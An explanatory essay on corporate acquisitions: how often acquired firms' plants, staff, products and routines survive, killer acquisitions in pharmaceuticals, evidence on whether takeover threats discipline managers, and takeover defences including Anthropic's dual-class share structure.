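Union Carbide declined for many years before it was sold. In 1984 a gas leak at its subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year the company fought off a hostile bid from GAF, a smaller chemical firm, partly by borrowing heavily to buy back its own shares. It then sold its battery business and other consumer brands to reduce its debts. By the time Dow Chemical agreed to buy it in 1999, for about $9.3 billion in stock, Union Carbide was much smaller but still profitable, and its shareholders received more than the market value of their shares.

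National Steel filed for bankruptcy in 2002, during a slump that ruined many American steelmakers. U.S. Steel and AK Steel both bid for its plants, and U.S. Steel won in 2003 with an offer of about $1 billion. National Steel had failed as a company. Its shareholders received nothing, and the federal pension insurer took responsibility for its underfunded pensions. But most of its operations survived, and its main steelworks kept running under U.S. Steel.

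Researchers would classify Union Carbide as an acquisition under almost any method, but National Steel's classification depends on whether they follow the company or its plants. Loderer and Waelchli would record a failure, because they stop following a company once it has left the stock exchange for financial reasons. Greenaway and colleagues count a closure only if the firm and all its plants disappear from the Swedish records. If any plant reappears under another firm, they record a merger or acquisition, so by their rule National Steel was acquired. Studies may therefore disagree about how often firms fail partly because they differ in how they classify bankrupt firms whose plants were sold.

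Researchers usually distinguish rescues from successful sales by looking at how firms were performing beforehand. Köke compared each German company's profits, as a percentage of its assets, with its industry's median. A year before the outcome, survivors were 0.9 percentage points above the median, acquired companies 0.5 points below it, and failing companies 9.3 points below. Failing companies had also cut their workforce by an average of 11%, while employment at acquired companies had barely changed. Most of the acquisitions were therefore probably not last-minute rescues, although many of the acquired companies were doing somewhat worse than their competitors.

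Other evidence makes acquired firms look even healthier. Greenaway and colleagues found that more productive Swedish manufacturers were more likely to be acquired and less likely to close. In the Netherlands, firms that had launched a new product without changing their production process were more likely to be acquired, which suggests that some buyers wanted the product. Buehler, Kaiser and Jaeger (2005), in *Merge or Fail?*, concluded from Swiss data for 1995–2000 that companies often merge to pursue growth opportunities. Irfan, Saha and Singh (2018), in *A random effects multinomial logit model for the determinants of exit modes*, found that among 4,408 American manufacturers, debt helped predict involuntary liquidation but not acquisition.

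Loderer and Waelchli found that companies more likely to default on their debts were less likely to be taken over. Of their results, this counts most directly against the idea that acquired companies are usually failing ones. If buyers regularly stepped in just before bankruptcy, companies at greater risk of default should be taken over more often. But Loderer and Waelchli point out that some buyers may wait until after a company has failed, as U.S. Steel did, and their data would miss those purchases.

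Averages can also hide two different groups of sellers. Bergström and colleagues found that among poorly performing Swedish firms, the worst were the most likely to merge, while among good performers, the best were. A method that looks for a single trend across performance levels could miss this pattern. Most of the Swedish firms were small or medium-sized and unlisted, so the balance between the two groups may differ among large companies.

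A low price can also suggest that the acquired company was in trouble. Buyers of listed companies normally pay more than the market price to persuade shareholders to sell. UBS paid about three billion francs for Credit Suisse, less than half of Credit Suisse's market value on the previous trading day. A database that records only the type of deal would put this purchase in the same category as Dow's purchase of Union Carbide.

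## What happens to a firm's plants, staff and routines after it is bought?

An acquirer can keep a plant running, as U.S. Steel did with National Steel's main steelworks after buying them in 2003. It can also close or resell a plant, discontinue a product, dismiss the staff or change how they work, and it can treat each part of the firm differently. Whether a firm survives an acquisition therefore depends on which part one tracks and for how long.

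### Plants and other sites

Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala (2011), in *Post-merger restructuring and the boundaries of the firm*, followed the plants of American manufacturers through changes of ownership. Within three years of buying a whole firm, acquirers had sold 27% of its plants, closed 19% and kept 54%. The 27% were sold as working plants, so about four-fifths of the firm's plants survived the first three years, unless the next owners closed some soon after buying them.

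Harford, Piotrowski and Qian (2024), in *Agglomeration and Post-Merger Restructuring*, extended the question to shops, offices and other workplaces. They matched 3,973 purchases by listed American companies between 1998 and 2016 to a database of establishments, or single places of business. The targets had 110,423 establishments in the year before the deals. Three years after each purchase, the researchers counted an establishment as kept if it belonged to the merged firm, sold if it belonged to another firm, and closed if it no longer existed.

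| Sites of the acquired firms | Kept | Sold | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maksimovic and colleagues: manufacturing plants, 1981–2000 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| Harford and colleagues: all industries, 1998–2016 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| of which, target in the buyer's own industry | 56% | 14% | 29% |
| of which, target in a supplier or customer industry | 39% | 19% | 42% |

Acquirers kept the same share of sites in both samples, but they closed far more in the later one. Harford and colleagues point out that the samples cover different periods and industries. A shop or branch office is also easier to close than a steelworks, and harder to sell as a separate business. The paper's figures count a small office and a large factory equally, so if acquirers mostly close small sites, the share of jobs or output that survives is higher than the share of sites.

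Some of the sites would have closed under their old owners too. If 10% of sites closed each year for ordinary reasons, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) would be gone after three years, almost as many as the 31% that disappeared after an acquisition. If 5% closed each year, only about 14% would be gone, and the acquisitions would account for more than half of the closures. The 31% is therefore a fair measure of how much of an acquired firm disappears, but it overstates how much disappears because of the acquisition.

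Location affects which sites an acquirer keeps. When a company bought a firm in its own industry, it was 5.4 percentage points more likely to close a site in a city where it already had one. Two nearby sites may duplicate each other, and closing one also reduces local competition. Acquirers were less likely to sell such sites, perhaps because a sale might strengthen a rival. After buying a firm in a supplier or customer industry, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to keep a site in a city where they already had one, presumably because a supplier or customer nearby is useful.

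Harford and colleagues found that the tendency to close duplicate sites was strongest where neighbouring sites gain little from each other. In industries that use few manufactured inputs, and so save little by sharing deliveries, a site in a shared city was 7.8 percentage points more likely to close. They found no clear effect in industries that use many manufactured inputs.

Acquirers are also more likely to keep sites in the target's main line of business than those in its peripheral businesses. Maksimovic and colleagues found that companies skilled at running their own peripheral divisions kept more of the plants they bought. An acquirer may therefore break up a large group with several unrelated businesses within a few years, even if nearly all of the group's factories stay open.

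### Products and projects

An acquirer can keep a firm's premises but drop its products. Harford and colleagues cite work by Hsu, Li and others, who found that acquirers discontinue product lines and consolidate their ranges after mergers. Much of this may be done to save money, since two similar ranges cost more to run than one. But a company can also buy a firm to stop a product before it reaches the market.

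Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) explain in *Killer Acquisitions* why a company can profit from buying a start-up and abandoning its drug. Suppose an established company earns $200 million from a drug, and a start-up has a similar one that would cost another $50 million to develop. If the start-up sold its drug, it would earn $90 million and the established company's profits would fall to $120 million. Development is therefore worth $40 million to the start-up. A company that owned both drugs would earn $240 million, only $40 million more than the established company earns now, so it would abandon the new drug rather than spend $50 million developing it. The established company would still pay up to $80 million for the start-up, because it would otherwise lose that much to competition, and the start-up would accept anything above $40 million.

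The motive weakens if several rivals already sell similar drugs, because the buyer then has less profit to protect. It also weakens if the buyer's own patent is about to expire, because cheap copies will then cut its profits anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these ideas on 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They could follow a project even after its owner changed. Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a drug, so the researchers looked for signs of activity, such as a patent application or progress in clinical trials. They classed a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. Buyers acquired 22% of the projects, and nearly a quarter of those overlapped.

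In an average year, 19.9% of projects showed some activity. Acquisition lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points for projects that did not overlap, and by a further 4.1 points for those that did. The extra fall is

4.1 ÷ (19.9 − 2.4) ≈ 23.4%.

Before the purchase, the overlapping projects had progressed much like the others, so buyers do not seem to have chosen drugs that were already failing. Most of the difference afterward came from projects that stopped at once and never resumed. As the theory predicts, development fell mostly in markets with few competing drugs. It fell less when the buyer's patent had under five years to run, although that result comes from a small sample.

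The effect was even larger among targets with only one drug, which suggests that buyers were not simply continuing the best of several projects and ending the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also found no sign that buyers used the target's technology in their later projects, as they might have if they had bought the company for that technology. Overlapping deals clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the American competition authorities, which is hard to explain unless some buyers wanted to avoid a review.

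Cunningham and colleagues estimate that only 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They call this estimate conservative. Ordinary failure ends far more drug projects, since earlier research suggests that companies abandon more than 80% of them.

Their leading example was a purchase of drug rights rather than a whole company. Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions, and had a monopoly on drugs of that type in the United States. In 2013 it bought the American development rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, later argued that Questcor had bought the rights to protect its monopoly.

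### Staff

Employees can leave even when the acquirer wants to keep them. J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School measured how often this happens after a company buys a high-tech start-up, using American census records from 1990 to 2011 that link employees to their employers. According to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*, the data include about 230,000 workers from 3,700 acquired start-ups and 1.6 million people hired in the usual way.

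Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that 33% of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. Kim gave a smaller ratio in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, saying that acquired workers were twice as likely to leave as regular hires with nearly identical profiles at the same company. In *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, Ng and Stuart (2022) used a different source, more than 30 million résumés, and also found much higher turnover among the staff of acquired companies that had raised venture capital.

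Kim's explanation in *Organizational Mismatch* (2020) is that most acquired employees had no say in the sale. When someone applies for a job and is hired, they and the employer have chosen each other. After an acquisition, an engineer who joined a company of thirty people may be working for one of thirty thousand, with a different manager and different prospects.

The comparison with regular hires is demanding because, as Kim notes in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), new hires are themselves prone to leave. The comparison shows whether buying a company is a good way to recruit. Showing whether the acquisition drove people away would also require knowing how many would have left the same start-ups had they stayed independent, since start-ups lose staff for many other reasons, including running out of money.

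Some of those who leave start companies. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim found that acquisitions substantially raise the rate at which a start-up's employees become founders. One reason may be that the new owner has other priorities and does not pursue their ideas. The drug maker Eli Lilly bought Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology company, in 1986, and most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left. Former employees launched Amylin, IDEC and Nanogen, so part of what Lilly had paid for ended up in new local firms.

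The loss can be even larger in research. Cunningham and colleagues found that only 22% of the inventors at acquired drug companies eventually worked for the acquirer, and those who did were no more productive than before.

*Acqui-hires* examines start-ups that companies bought mainly for their people. If the start-up's know-how was disruptive, the buyer tended to keep the team together inside an existing business unit and give the founder a high-status position. Otherwise, it tended to disperse the team. Founders were more likely to leave early if these arrangements did not suit the kind of knowledge they had brought.

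There is less evidence on ordinary employees of large targets. Most early work concerned top managers, who are easy to identify from annual reports. In 1988, James Walsh found that acquired companies lost senior managers faster than similar independent ones for several years after the acquisition. A merged company needs only one chief executive and one finance director, so these departures may be a poor guide to what happens to other staff.

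Newer studies, including two cited by Harford and colleagues, use employment records to follow the whole workforce. Gehrke, Maug and others studied how German firms restructured their workforces after mergers. Ma, Ouimet and Simintzi documented how merged firms reallocated labour as technology spread through them.

Harford and colleagues also checked whether acquirers that closed a site moved its staff to another one nearby. After a closure, the merged firm's employment in the same city fell in 90% of cases. In 57% of cases it fell by as many people as had worked at the closed site. Most acquirers therefore did not keep everyone, although it is unclear from these totals whether the people who left had come from the target or the acquirer.

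### Routines

Routines, or repeated ways of working, are much harder to trace than plants or people because no register records how a company approves a loan or inspects a weld. What happens to routines depends partly on why the buyer wanted the firm.

An acquirer that wants to save money by combining two businesses usually has to impose its own methods. A bank that buys another normally moves the customers' accounts to its own computer system, because running two systems costs more. The branches and most of the tellers may stay, but the tellers follow the buyer's rules for checking identities, pricing loans and referring difficult cases to a manager.

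An acquirer can also leave the target alone. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, is known for letting the businesses it buys carry on largely as before. This preserves their routines but gives up most of the savings from combining operations. In a 1991 book on managing acquisitions, Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison called this approach preservation and called combining the companies absorption. They used a third term, symbiosis, for cases in which the companies at first stay separate and gradually learn from each other.

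The acquirer can also copy the target's methods. Disney bought the animation studio Pixar in 2006, kept it as a separate studio, and also put Pixar's leaders in charge of Disney's own animation. They brought Pixar's practice of having directors criticize one another's unfinished films. Disney needed the people to transfer the method, as one would expect if much of a routine is tacit. A buyer that loses a third of a team in the first year may be unable to do what the team did, even if it keeps the team's patents and documents.

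Laurence Capron and Will Mitchell surveyed companies in Europe and North America that had bought a competitor, and found that transfers in both directions were common, including transfers of research skills, manufacturing know-how and marketing resources. In related work, Capron found that selling the target's assets or moving its resources elsewhere carried a significant risk of harming the acquisition's performance. Such surveys depend on managers' memories, and managers at the acquiring firm may overrate what they taught the target.

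Plant records offer indirect evidence. Maksimovic and colleagues found that plants became more productive if the acquirer kept them, but not if it sold them. Acquirers may have kept the plants with the most room for improvement. But a plant rarely becomes more productive unless people change how they work, so some of these plants probably survived because their routines changed. Harford and colleagues also found productivity gains at sites the acquirer kept, mainly where neighbouring sites could share deliveries or knowledge.

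Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, studied the clash between two sets of routines in a laboratory, where they could rule out most other causes. They formed small "firms" of a manager and an employee, who each had the same 16 photographs of office scenes. The manager had to describe eight of them so that the employee could pick them out in the right order. The faster the pair finished, the more they earned.

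At first a manager might need a full sentence to distinguish one photograph from another, mentioning how many people were in it, where they sat and what they were doing. After many rounds, a word or two was enough. Each pair had developed a shorthand that meant little to anyone else. This shorthand was a small routine that neither person could have used alone.

Weber and Camerer then merged the firms, so that one manager had to work with the employee from the other firm as well as their own. Performance fell. The new employee had practised the task and knew the photographs, but had learned different names for them. The participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they tended to blame the shortfall on the people from the other firm rather than on the difficulty of combining two sets of names.

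In the experiment, merging made the two firms slower even though nobody had lost a job or a pension and the firms had no reason to be rivals. A real company has far more to relearn, but it also has years to do it and can write manuals and move staff between sites. The result is therefore better evidence that routines clash than of how long the damage lasts.

The participants' misplaced blame may be the more important finding for large companies. If managers think the target's staff are incompetent or stubborn, they are likely to dismiss them or impose the buyer's methods faster. Either response could destroy working routines that would have been useful once both sides understood them.

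### Later sales and spin-offs

An acquirer may eventually divest, or part with, the whole business. In a 1992 study, Steven Kaplan and Michael Weisbach followed 271 American acquisitions made from 1971 to 1982 and found that the buyers had divested about 44% of the targets by the end of 1989. The median divestiture came seven years after the purchase, so roughly 22% of all the targets had passed to new owners within that time.

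CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Breakups* (2020) describes a later and larger study of 1,365 acquisitions by S&P 500 firms between 1983 and 2010, excluding heavily regulated industries such as utilities. Of these acquisitions, 46% ended in a break-up. This is surprisingly close to the earlier figure, given how much the American takeover market changed in between.

The studies differ more on how many of these endings were failures. Kaplan and Weisbach judged 34% to 50% of the divestitures unsuccessful, counting only those they could classify. If the same was true of the rest, failed purchases made up about 15% to 22% of all the deals. In the later study, up to 77% of the break-ups counted as failures, which would be as many as 35% of all deals. Owners also sell businesses that have done well, because another company offers a high price or they want to concentrate on something else.

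In Kaplan and Weisbach's sample, buyers were almost four times as likely to divest a target in an unrelated business as one in a related business. An unrelated target is easier to detach because the buyer had less reason to combine its factories, staff and computer systems with its own. A lasting purchase may therefore preserve less of the original firm than a temporary one. A buyer that completely absorbs a rival can't later sell it as a separate business, so the rival never appears in the divestiture figures.

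Divestitures also distort the evidence on how acquired businesses perform. Ravenscraft and Scherer (1985), in *The Profitability of Mergers*, linked 27 years of mergers to financial records for roughly 3,700 lines of business at some 456 manufacturing corporations. They found that profits relative to assets fell after mergers by more than the usual drift back towards the average would explain. The true record was probably worse, because companies had already sold many unprofitable acquisitions, which were then missing from the data. In their 1987 book, Ravenscraft and Scherer estimated that companies later sold roughly a third of what they had acquired in the 1960s and 1970s.

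Most divestitures move a business from one owner to another. A spin-off, in which the owner gives its shareholders shares in the business as a new company, can make an acquired firm independent again. The online marketplace eBay bought the payments company PayPal for about $1.5 billion in 2002 and spun it off in 2015. By then the stock market valued PayPal more highly than eBay. Any record that treated the 2002 acquisition as PayPal's death would have needed revising after the spin-off.

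The largest recent example is the break-up of General Electric, which was on the first Fortune 500 list in 1955. Over decades, GE had bought and sold businesses in fields from broadcasting to banking. In November 2021 it announced that it would split into three companies. It spun off its medical equipment business as GE HealthCare in January 2023 and its energy business as GE Vernova in April 2024. The original company kept the jet engine business and now operates as GE Aerospace.

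GE never lost its independence, but some of its businesses came from companies it bought. In 2004 it bought Amersham, a British company that made substances for medical imaging and equipment for producing drugs. GE sold the drug production business to Danaher in 2020 for about $21 billion, and the imaging business went to GE HealthCare. Amersham's two main businesses thus survived for two decades after the acquisition and now have unrelated owners.

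GE also bought most of the power and grid operations of the French company Alstom in 2015, and they became part of GE Vernova, its energy business, when GE spun it off. In 2024 the French electricity company EDF bought the part that makes steam turbines for nuclear power stations. Engineers who had stayed in the same job in that part since 2014 would have worked for Alstom, GE, GE Vernova and EDF within ten years.

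### Large firms and start-ups

A large firm is much less likely than a start-up to disappear completely after an acquisition because it has more sites. If each site had a 31% chance of closing within three years, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of a firm's sites would close would be 0.31^*n*, which is 31% for a firm with one site and about 0.3% for a firm with five. Closures are not actually independent, because a slump or a change of strategy can affect every site at once. Even so, a firm with hundreds of sites will almost certainly have some that stay open.

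More than half of the companies in Cunningham and colleagues' data started developing only one drug. If the acquirer ends that project and most of the inventors leave, little remains of the company except its patents. A large drug company that lost one product this way would still have dozens of others.

However, Harford and colleagues found that acquirers kept a smaller share of sites from mid-sized targets than from the smallest or largest ones. They kept 62% of sites if the target had five or fewer, 42% if it had between 26 and 50, and 56% if it had more than 50. The smallest targets may have had no sites to spare. Mid-sized targets were perhaps large enough to duplicate much of what the buyer had, but too small to keep a separate organization. The largest may have been too big to absorb quickly.

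Large targets may also have more influence over how the combined firm works. Ravenscraft and Scherer found that mergers between firms of roughly equal size fared best, while those of conglomerates, which buy unrelated businesses, fared worst. In a merger of equals, neither firm can easily impose its methods on the other. A start-up with thirty employees is unlikely to change a company with thirty thousand unless the buyer puts the acquired firm's people in charge, as Disney did with Pixar's.

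The evidence on staff is the least balanced, because the best of it concerns high-tech start-ups, whose employees have scarce skills and can often find other jobs easily. Workers at a large steelworks or food factory usually have fewer alternatives nearby, so they are less likely to quit in large numbers after an acquisition. The greater danger there is that the acquirer closes the site or cuts jobs.

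The physical business is the part of a large firm most likely to last. Most of its sites will probably still be operating three years after the purchase, a little over half of them under the acquirer, but there is a substantial chance that the acquirer will later sell whatever it has kept separate. Senior managers tend to leave early. Routines are the hardest to judge, but they probably last longest where the acquirer leaves a plant or division intact with its experienced staff, and change soonest where it combines the firm's work with its own. A start-up's technology may also survive the purchase, but if the acquirer shelves the project or the team leaves, very little of the original organization may remain after a year or two.

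## Does the threat of takeover restrain the people who run large firms?

A chief executive can lose their job in a takeover even when the company's factories keep running. The American legal scholar Henry Manne based an influential theory on this in his 1965 article *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*. He argued that control of a company is a valuable asset, that outsiders compete to buy it, and that this competition protects small shareholders from bad managers. If he was right, the managers of a large firm are less secure than the firm itself, and acquisition limits their power even when the firm survives.

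### Manne's argument

*Cash Tender Offers for Shares* (Manne, 1967) argues that the threat of takeover restrains managers. When managers run a company badly, some shareholders sell, and the share price falls. The low price attracts outsiders who think they could do better. They buy control, improve the company and profit as the shares recover. Managers of other companies face the same threat, so they try to keep their own share prices high.

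Suppose a company has 100 million shares, which trade at $30 but would be worth $50 under better managers. A bidder who buys them all at $40 pays $4 billion for a company that could be worth $5 billion. The old shareholders receive $1 billion more than the market price, the bidder gains another $1 billion, and the old managers lose their jobs.

Takeovers matter most for their effect on managers at firms that are not acquired, because buyers acquire only about one in twenty listed American companies each year. Manne thought these managers did not need to understand the process, since those who ignored the pressure would not keep their jobs.

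Before 1965, economists mostly explained mergers as ways to cut costs or reduce competition. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, credits Manne with adding a third motive, replacing inefficient managers, but notes that Manne never specified what the new managers would do better. The theory also assumes that share prices reflect the quality of management fairly well, which was a bold assumption at the time.

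### Profit, size and the choice of target

If takeovers remove bad managers, unprofitable companies should be the usual targets. The Cambridge economist Ajit Singh tested this on British companies, first in a 1971 book and then in an article, *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm* (Singh, 1975). Acquired companies were less profitable on average than those that stayed independent, but the two groups overlapped heavily. *Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) reports that using profitability alone to sort the companies of 1967–70 into acquired and surviving would have misclassified 46% of them, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

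Size predicted acquisition better than profitability did, and the largest companies were much less likely to be bought. An unprofitable company could therefore protect itself better by growing than by becoming more profitable, and the fastest way to grow was to buy other companies.

Later British research supports both parts of this conclusion. Dickerson, Gibson and Tsakalotos (1998) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in profitability reduced a company's chance of being taken over by more than 20%. In a later study that Cosh and Hughes describe, making an acquisition reduced the chance by 27% in 1948–70 and by 32% in 1975–90, mainly because the buyer became larger. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but buying another company seems to have protected managers at least as well as a large rise in profitability.

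A 20% reduction in takeover risk is compatible with Singh's 46% error rate. If higher profitability lowers a company's yearly risk from 5% to 4%, the difference is noticeable across thousands of companies, but most badly run companies will still escape a takeover in any given year.

Defenders of Manne's theory can reply that the threat of takeover improves companies before anyone bids for them, so targets would look ordinary even if the threat worked very well. This is a fair objection to judging the theory only by the companies that buyers choose. It also makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders could count either many badly run targets or very few as evidence for it.

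Size may protect firms less in the United States, where Loderer and Waelchli found that it had no clear effect on the risk of takeover. Even in Britain, medium-sized companies were sometimes the most likely targets.

### Do low share prices attract buyers?

Investors who expect a bid push up the share price in advance. If they think the company in the example has an even chance of receiving the $40 offer, its shares will trade at about $35 rather than $30. The higher price makes the managers look better than they are. A bidder may also have to offer more than $40 to pay the usual premium over the market price.

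Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang argue in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2011) that this helps explain why earlier American studies found little connection between low valuations and takeovers. They estimated how far each company's value fell short of that of successful companies with similar characteristics. A company at the 75th percentile of this shortfall was one percentage point more likely to receive a bid in the following year than a company at the 25th percentile. The average chance of a bid was about 6%.

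Edmans and colleagues then looked for price falls that had nothing to do with management. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund may have to sell shares in companies that are doing well, which pushes down their prices. Using these price falls, they estimated that the same increase in the shortfall raised the chance of a bid by seven percentage points.

The larger estimate is doubtful. Wardlaw's *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns* (2020) showed that the standard measure of selling pressure accidentally includes the share's return in the same quarter. Once Wardlaw removed that return, withdrawals barely moved prices. The one-point difference does not depend on this measure, but it may partly reflect other differences between the companies.

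### Do the new owners do better?

The theory also requires buyers to be better managers than the people they replace. In Singh's data for 1955–60, acquirers were larger than their targets by 1.5 standard deviations but more profitable by only 0.41. By 1967–70 the gap in profitability was too small to distinguish from chance.

Singh also compared each merged company's profitability with that of the two original companies combined, allowing for changes in their industries. Three years after the takeovers of 1955–60, 77% of the merged companies were less profitable by this measure. Cosh and Hughes report that British studies of later takeovers give more mixed results for profits, partly because accounting rules changed in the 1980s. None of the studies they review found that announcing a takeover made the acquirer's shareholders richer.

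Hostile takeovers, which the target's board opposes, fit Manne's theory better. In a study of 65 hostile and 139 friendly British takeovers from 1985 to 1996, Cosh and Paul Guest found that profitability rose significantly after the hostile ones but not after the friendly ones. Profits at the hostile targets had also fallen in the year before the bid. But the buyers' shares did not perform significantly better after hostile takeovers than after friendly ones. A broader review of the evidence, *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, concludes that the market for corporate control produces no meaningful benefits.

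### How chief executives lose their jobs

Chief executives of large companies fairly often lose their jobs when their companies are acquired. Coates and Kraakman (2010), in *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies*, counted 194 friendly acquisitions between 1993 and 2004 in which the target's chief executive lost the post, about 16 a year. Between 1993 and 2001, boards visibly dismissed 72 chief executives under 60, about eight a year.

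The second figure leaves out older chief executives and anyone the board quietly persuaded to resign. Jenter and Lewellen (2020) found in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* that departures caused by poor performance are much more common than earlier counts of forced exits suggested. Deals may therefore remove fewer failing chief executives than boards do. Deals accounted for about a seventh of all chief executive departures in 1993 and 2003, and between a quarter and a third in 2000 and 2001.

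A chief executive who leaves through a deal has not necessarily failed. Coates and Kraakman cite evidence that the target company initiates most friendly deals. In their own data, company sales were most common around the chief executive's fifth year, and they suggest that some chief executives may sell to avoid a tougher evaluation by the board. They found that poor performance made both sales and dismissals more likely, though different measures of performance predicted each. Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton found that poor share returns predicted departures arranged by the board but not those that followed a takeover or delisting.

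Singh's British data also give the theory little support. Executives of unsuccessful companies were about as likely to keep their jobs after a takeover as executives of successful ones. Senior managers leave acquired companies quickly, but buyers seem to replace good and bad managers alike.

Payoffs to directors and executives weaken the threat further. Manne noted that a merger usually involves some form of side payment to the directors when no shareholder has a controlling stake. Many chief executives now have a golden parachute, a contract that promises them a large sum if they lose their job after a takeover. A generous one gives the chief executive less reason to fear a takeover, as well as less reason to resist it.

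### Defences against a takeover

The best-known defence is the poison pill, which allows every shareholder except the bidder to buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, and a bidder buys 20 million of them. The pill lets the other shareholders buy 80 million new shares at $5 each. If they all do, the company is worth $1.4 billion, including the $400 million they paid, and has 180 million shares worth about $7.78 each. The bidder's stake shrinks from 20% to 11% and loses about $44 million in value, which goes to the other shareholders.

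Bidders almost never trigger a poison pill, so it works mainly as a deterrent. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985, and a board can adopt one without a shareholder vote. A hostile bidder must then persuade the directors to withdraw it or persuade shareholders to elect new directors who will.

A staggered board slows a bidder who tries to take over a company by replacing its directors. Shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year, so the bidder needs to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000 and found that an effective staggered board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. Many large companies have since given up staggered boards under pressure from investors, but their directors can still adopt a poison pill at short notice.

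Shares with extra votes give the strongest protection against takeover. A founder who owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each has about 53% of the votes if all other shares have one vote each. No outsider can then win control without the founder's consent, however high the offer.

This arrangement has become common. Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter show that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

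Giving founders extra votes has not obviously hurt investors. Technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, which may explain some of the difference. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder whom nobody can remove begins to fail.

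### When takeovers become harder

Researchers have tested whether the threat of takeover changes managers' behaviour by studying what happens when it weakens. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed business combination laws. If a bidder bought a large stake without the board's approval, these laws prevented it from merging with the company or buying its major assets for several years. A company is subject to the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its factories are, so economists can compare factories in the same place whose owners have different levels of protection.

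In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After the laws passed, protected companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers who had less fear of takeover avoided difficult decisions rather than building empires. In 2010, Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that profits fell only in industries with little competition. If so, the threat of takeover matters most where customers have few alternatives, which is often the case when a few large firms dominate.

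However, the laws may not have made takeovers much harder. Boards in most states could already use a poison pill, which is a stronger defence. Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined five decades of hostile bids and found that business combination laws had no discernible effect on their number. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry showed in 2018 that the results of several earlier studies change once researchers account for other laws, court rulings and the companies that lobbied for protection. The fall in productivity may therefore have had another cause, and the evidence for a "quiet life" is weaker than it first appeared.

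Individual cases show more clearly that a bid can change a company even if it fails. Union Carbide's managers fended off GAF by borrowing to buy back shares, which gave shareholders much of what a successful bidder might have extracted, though this does not show that the company became better run.

### Anthropic's share structure

Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, went public in November 2026 with a structure that rules out a hostile takeover. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the share sale, describes this structure. According to the Associated Press, the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so few buyers could have afforded it anyway.

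The public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never have more than 49.9% of the votes. A single Class F share has the other 50.1% on most matters that go to shareholders. It belongs to a holding company owned by the company's seven co-founders and gives them no claim on profits.

The founders' own stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. Together the seven therefore own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and all of their Class F votes.

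Anthropic's founders could still outvote a bidder who bought every Class A share, and the bidder could not choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors through a separate special share. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, but the trust's power has no expiry date. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

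Anthropic's leaders still face a check, since directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive. But an outsider cannot force a dismissal by offering shareholders a high price.

Anthropic justifies the structure by its status as a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A buyer interested only in the share price might abandon that balance. The structure would also help the founders stay in power if they abandoned the balance themselves or managed the company badly.

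### Whose interests the threat serves

Manne defined poor management as any policy that produces a lower share price than a feasible alternative would. By this standard, refusing to sell a profitable but dangerous product is poor management, while buying a competitor's drug to shelve it is good management if the buyer's share price rises. The threat of takeover can therefore push managers to pursue monopoly profits as well as efficiency.

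Takeovers can also hurt workers. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that some of the gains from hostile takeovers come from breaking unwritten promises to employees, such as higher pay later in a career in return for loyalty early on. Employees who expect a new owner to break such promises have less reason to learn skills that are useful only at that company. The higher wages that Bertrand and Mullainathan found at companies protected from takeover fit this argument, but they could also mean that managers were avoiding disputes at the shareholders' expense.

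Defenders of the market for corporate control reply that workers and customers have contracts, regulators and the courts to protect them. Shareholders receive only what remains after everyone else has been paid, so they have the strongest reason to object to waste. A manager who must serve every group can also justify almost any decision as good for one of them. This reply is least convincing when a company is doing something so new that no law yet prevents the harm it could cause.

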